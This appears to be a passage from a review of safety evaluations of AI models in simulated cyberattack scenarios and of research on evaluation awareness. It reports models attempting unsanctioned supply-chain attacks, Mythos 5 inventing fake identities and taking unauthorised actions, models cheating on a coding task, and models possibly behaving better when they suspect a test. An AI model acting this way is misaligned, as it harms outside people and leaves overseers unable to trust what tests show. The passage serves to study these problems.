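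The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
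| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Attacks became more common with each of these OpenAI models, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had also reported. Among Anthropic's models, they rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then almost disappeared. Greater capability alone may explain part of the rise. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, and a more capable model can overcome more of those. The other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

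GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret because the tool results really were fabricated. The model might behave differently if it thought real people were involved, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or stated belief that it is being tested, can distort these results in two directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, while one that suspects its behaviour is being tested may be more careful than usual.

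The second possibility makes it hard to tell why Anthropic's newer models did better. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of the runs, but much more often in the newer models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't be confident that the newer models are better aligned.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, examined the original runs and found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43. The assessment called the invention of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether training improved the newer models or those models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's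 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's September results are harder to explain by test recognition. Anthropic gave models the record of the real Mythos 5 incident, up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and let each take the next step. Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent and Opus 5 every time. The record came from the real internet, so no badly simulated website could reveal the test. But the test covered only one step, and the newer models may have noticed that they were continuing another model's work. Opus 5 also almost never held back when it continued the internal research model's attack.

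In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) changed models' awareness directly by adding a line to a coding task designed to tempt them to cheat. The line said that the task measured agents' behaviour. Adding it reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work on one task.

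If Mythos 5.1 responds to such a line as weakly as Fable 5.1 did, test recognition is less likely to explain its good behaviour in the UK scenarios. However, the line would also have little effect on a model that already suspected a test. A low rate of cheating by Fable 5.2 in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's investigators read a model's activations during behavioural tests and look for signs that awareness of being tested affected a choice. The share of test records with strong signs rose from 32 percent for Opus 5 to 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

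### Whether larger models recognise tests more often

Those figures compare successive releases, which differ in training as well as size. Open models allow a closer look at size, but the results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that awareness of being evaluated follows a power law across four model families, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor always multiplies its awareness by the same amount. This would let developers predict the awareness of models they have not yet built.

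*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no general law relating evaluation awareness to model size. Within a family, awareness sometimes rose and then fell with size, or only fell. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the layer where a probe could best detect awareness was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. A study that probes every model at the same depth could therefore mistake a change in where awareness is represented for a change in its strength. Manek's denser sampling within families makes a universal law doubtful, though awareness could still tend to rise with size in some families.

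*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer identified the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. But it might be detecting the tidy, exam-like style of many test prompts. Manek also found that the probes' signals were consistently stronger than any sign in the models' behaviour.

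A model could score highly on these measures and still make the mistake that Mythos 5 made. As with the syllogisms, its errors depend on where it sets its cut-off as well as how well it can tell cases apart. A model that readily calls things tests will recognise more tests but also mistake more real situations for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that simulation awareness appeared in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use. The studies of model size measure how well activations separate tests from real use, but not where a model sets its cut-off when it has a task to finish.
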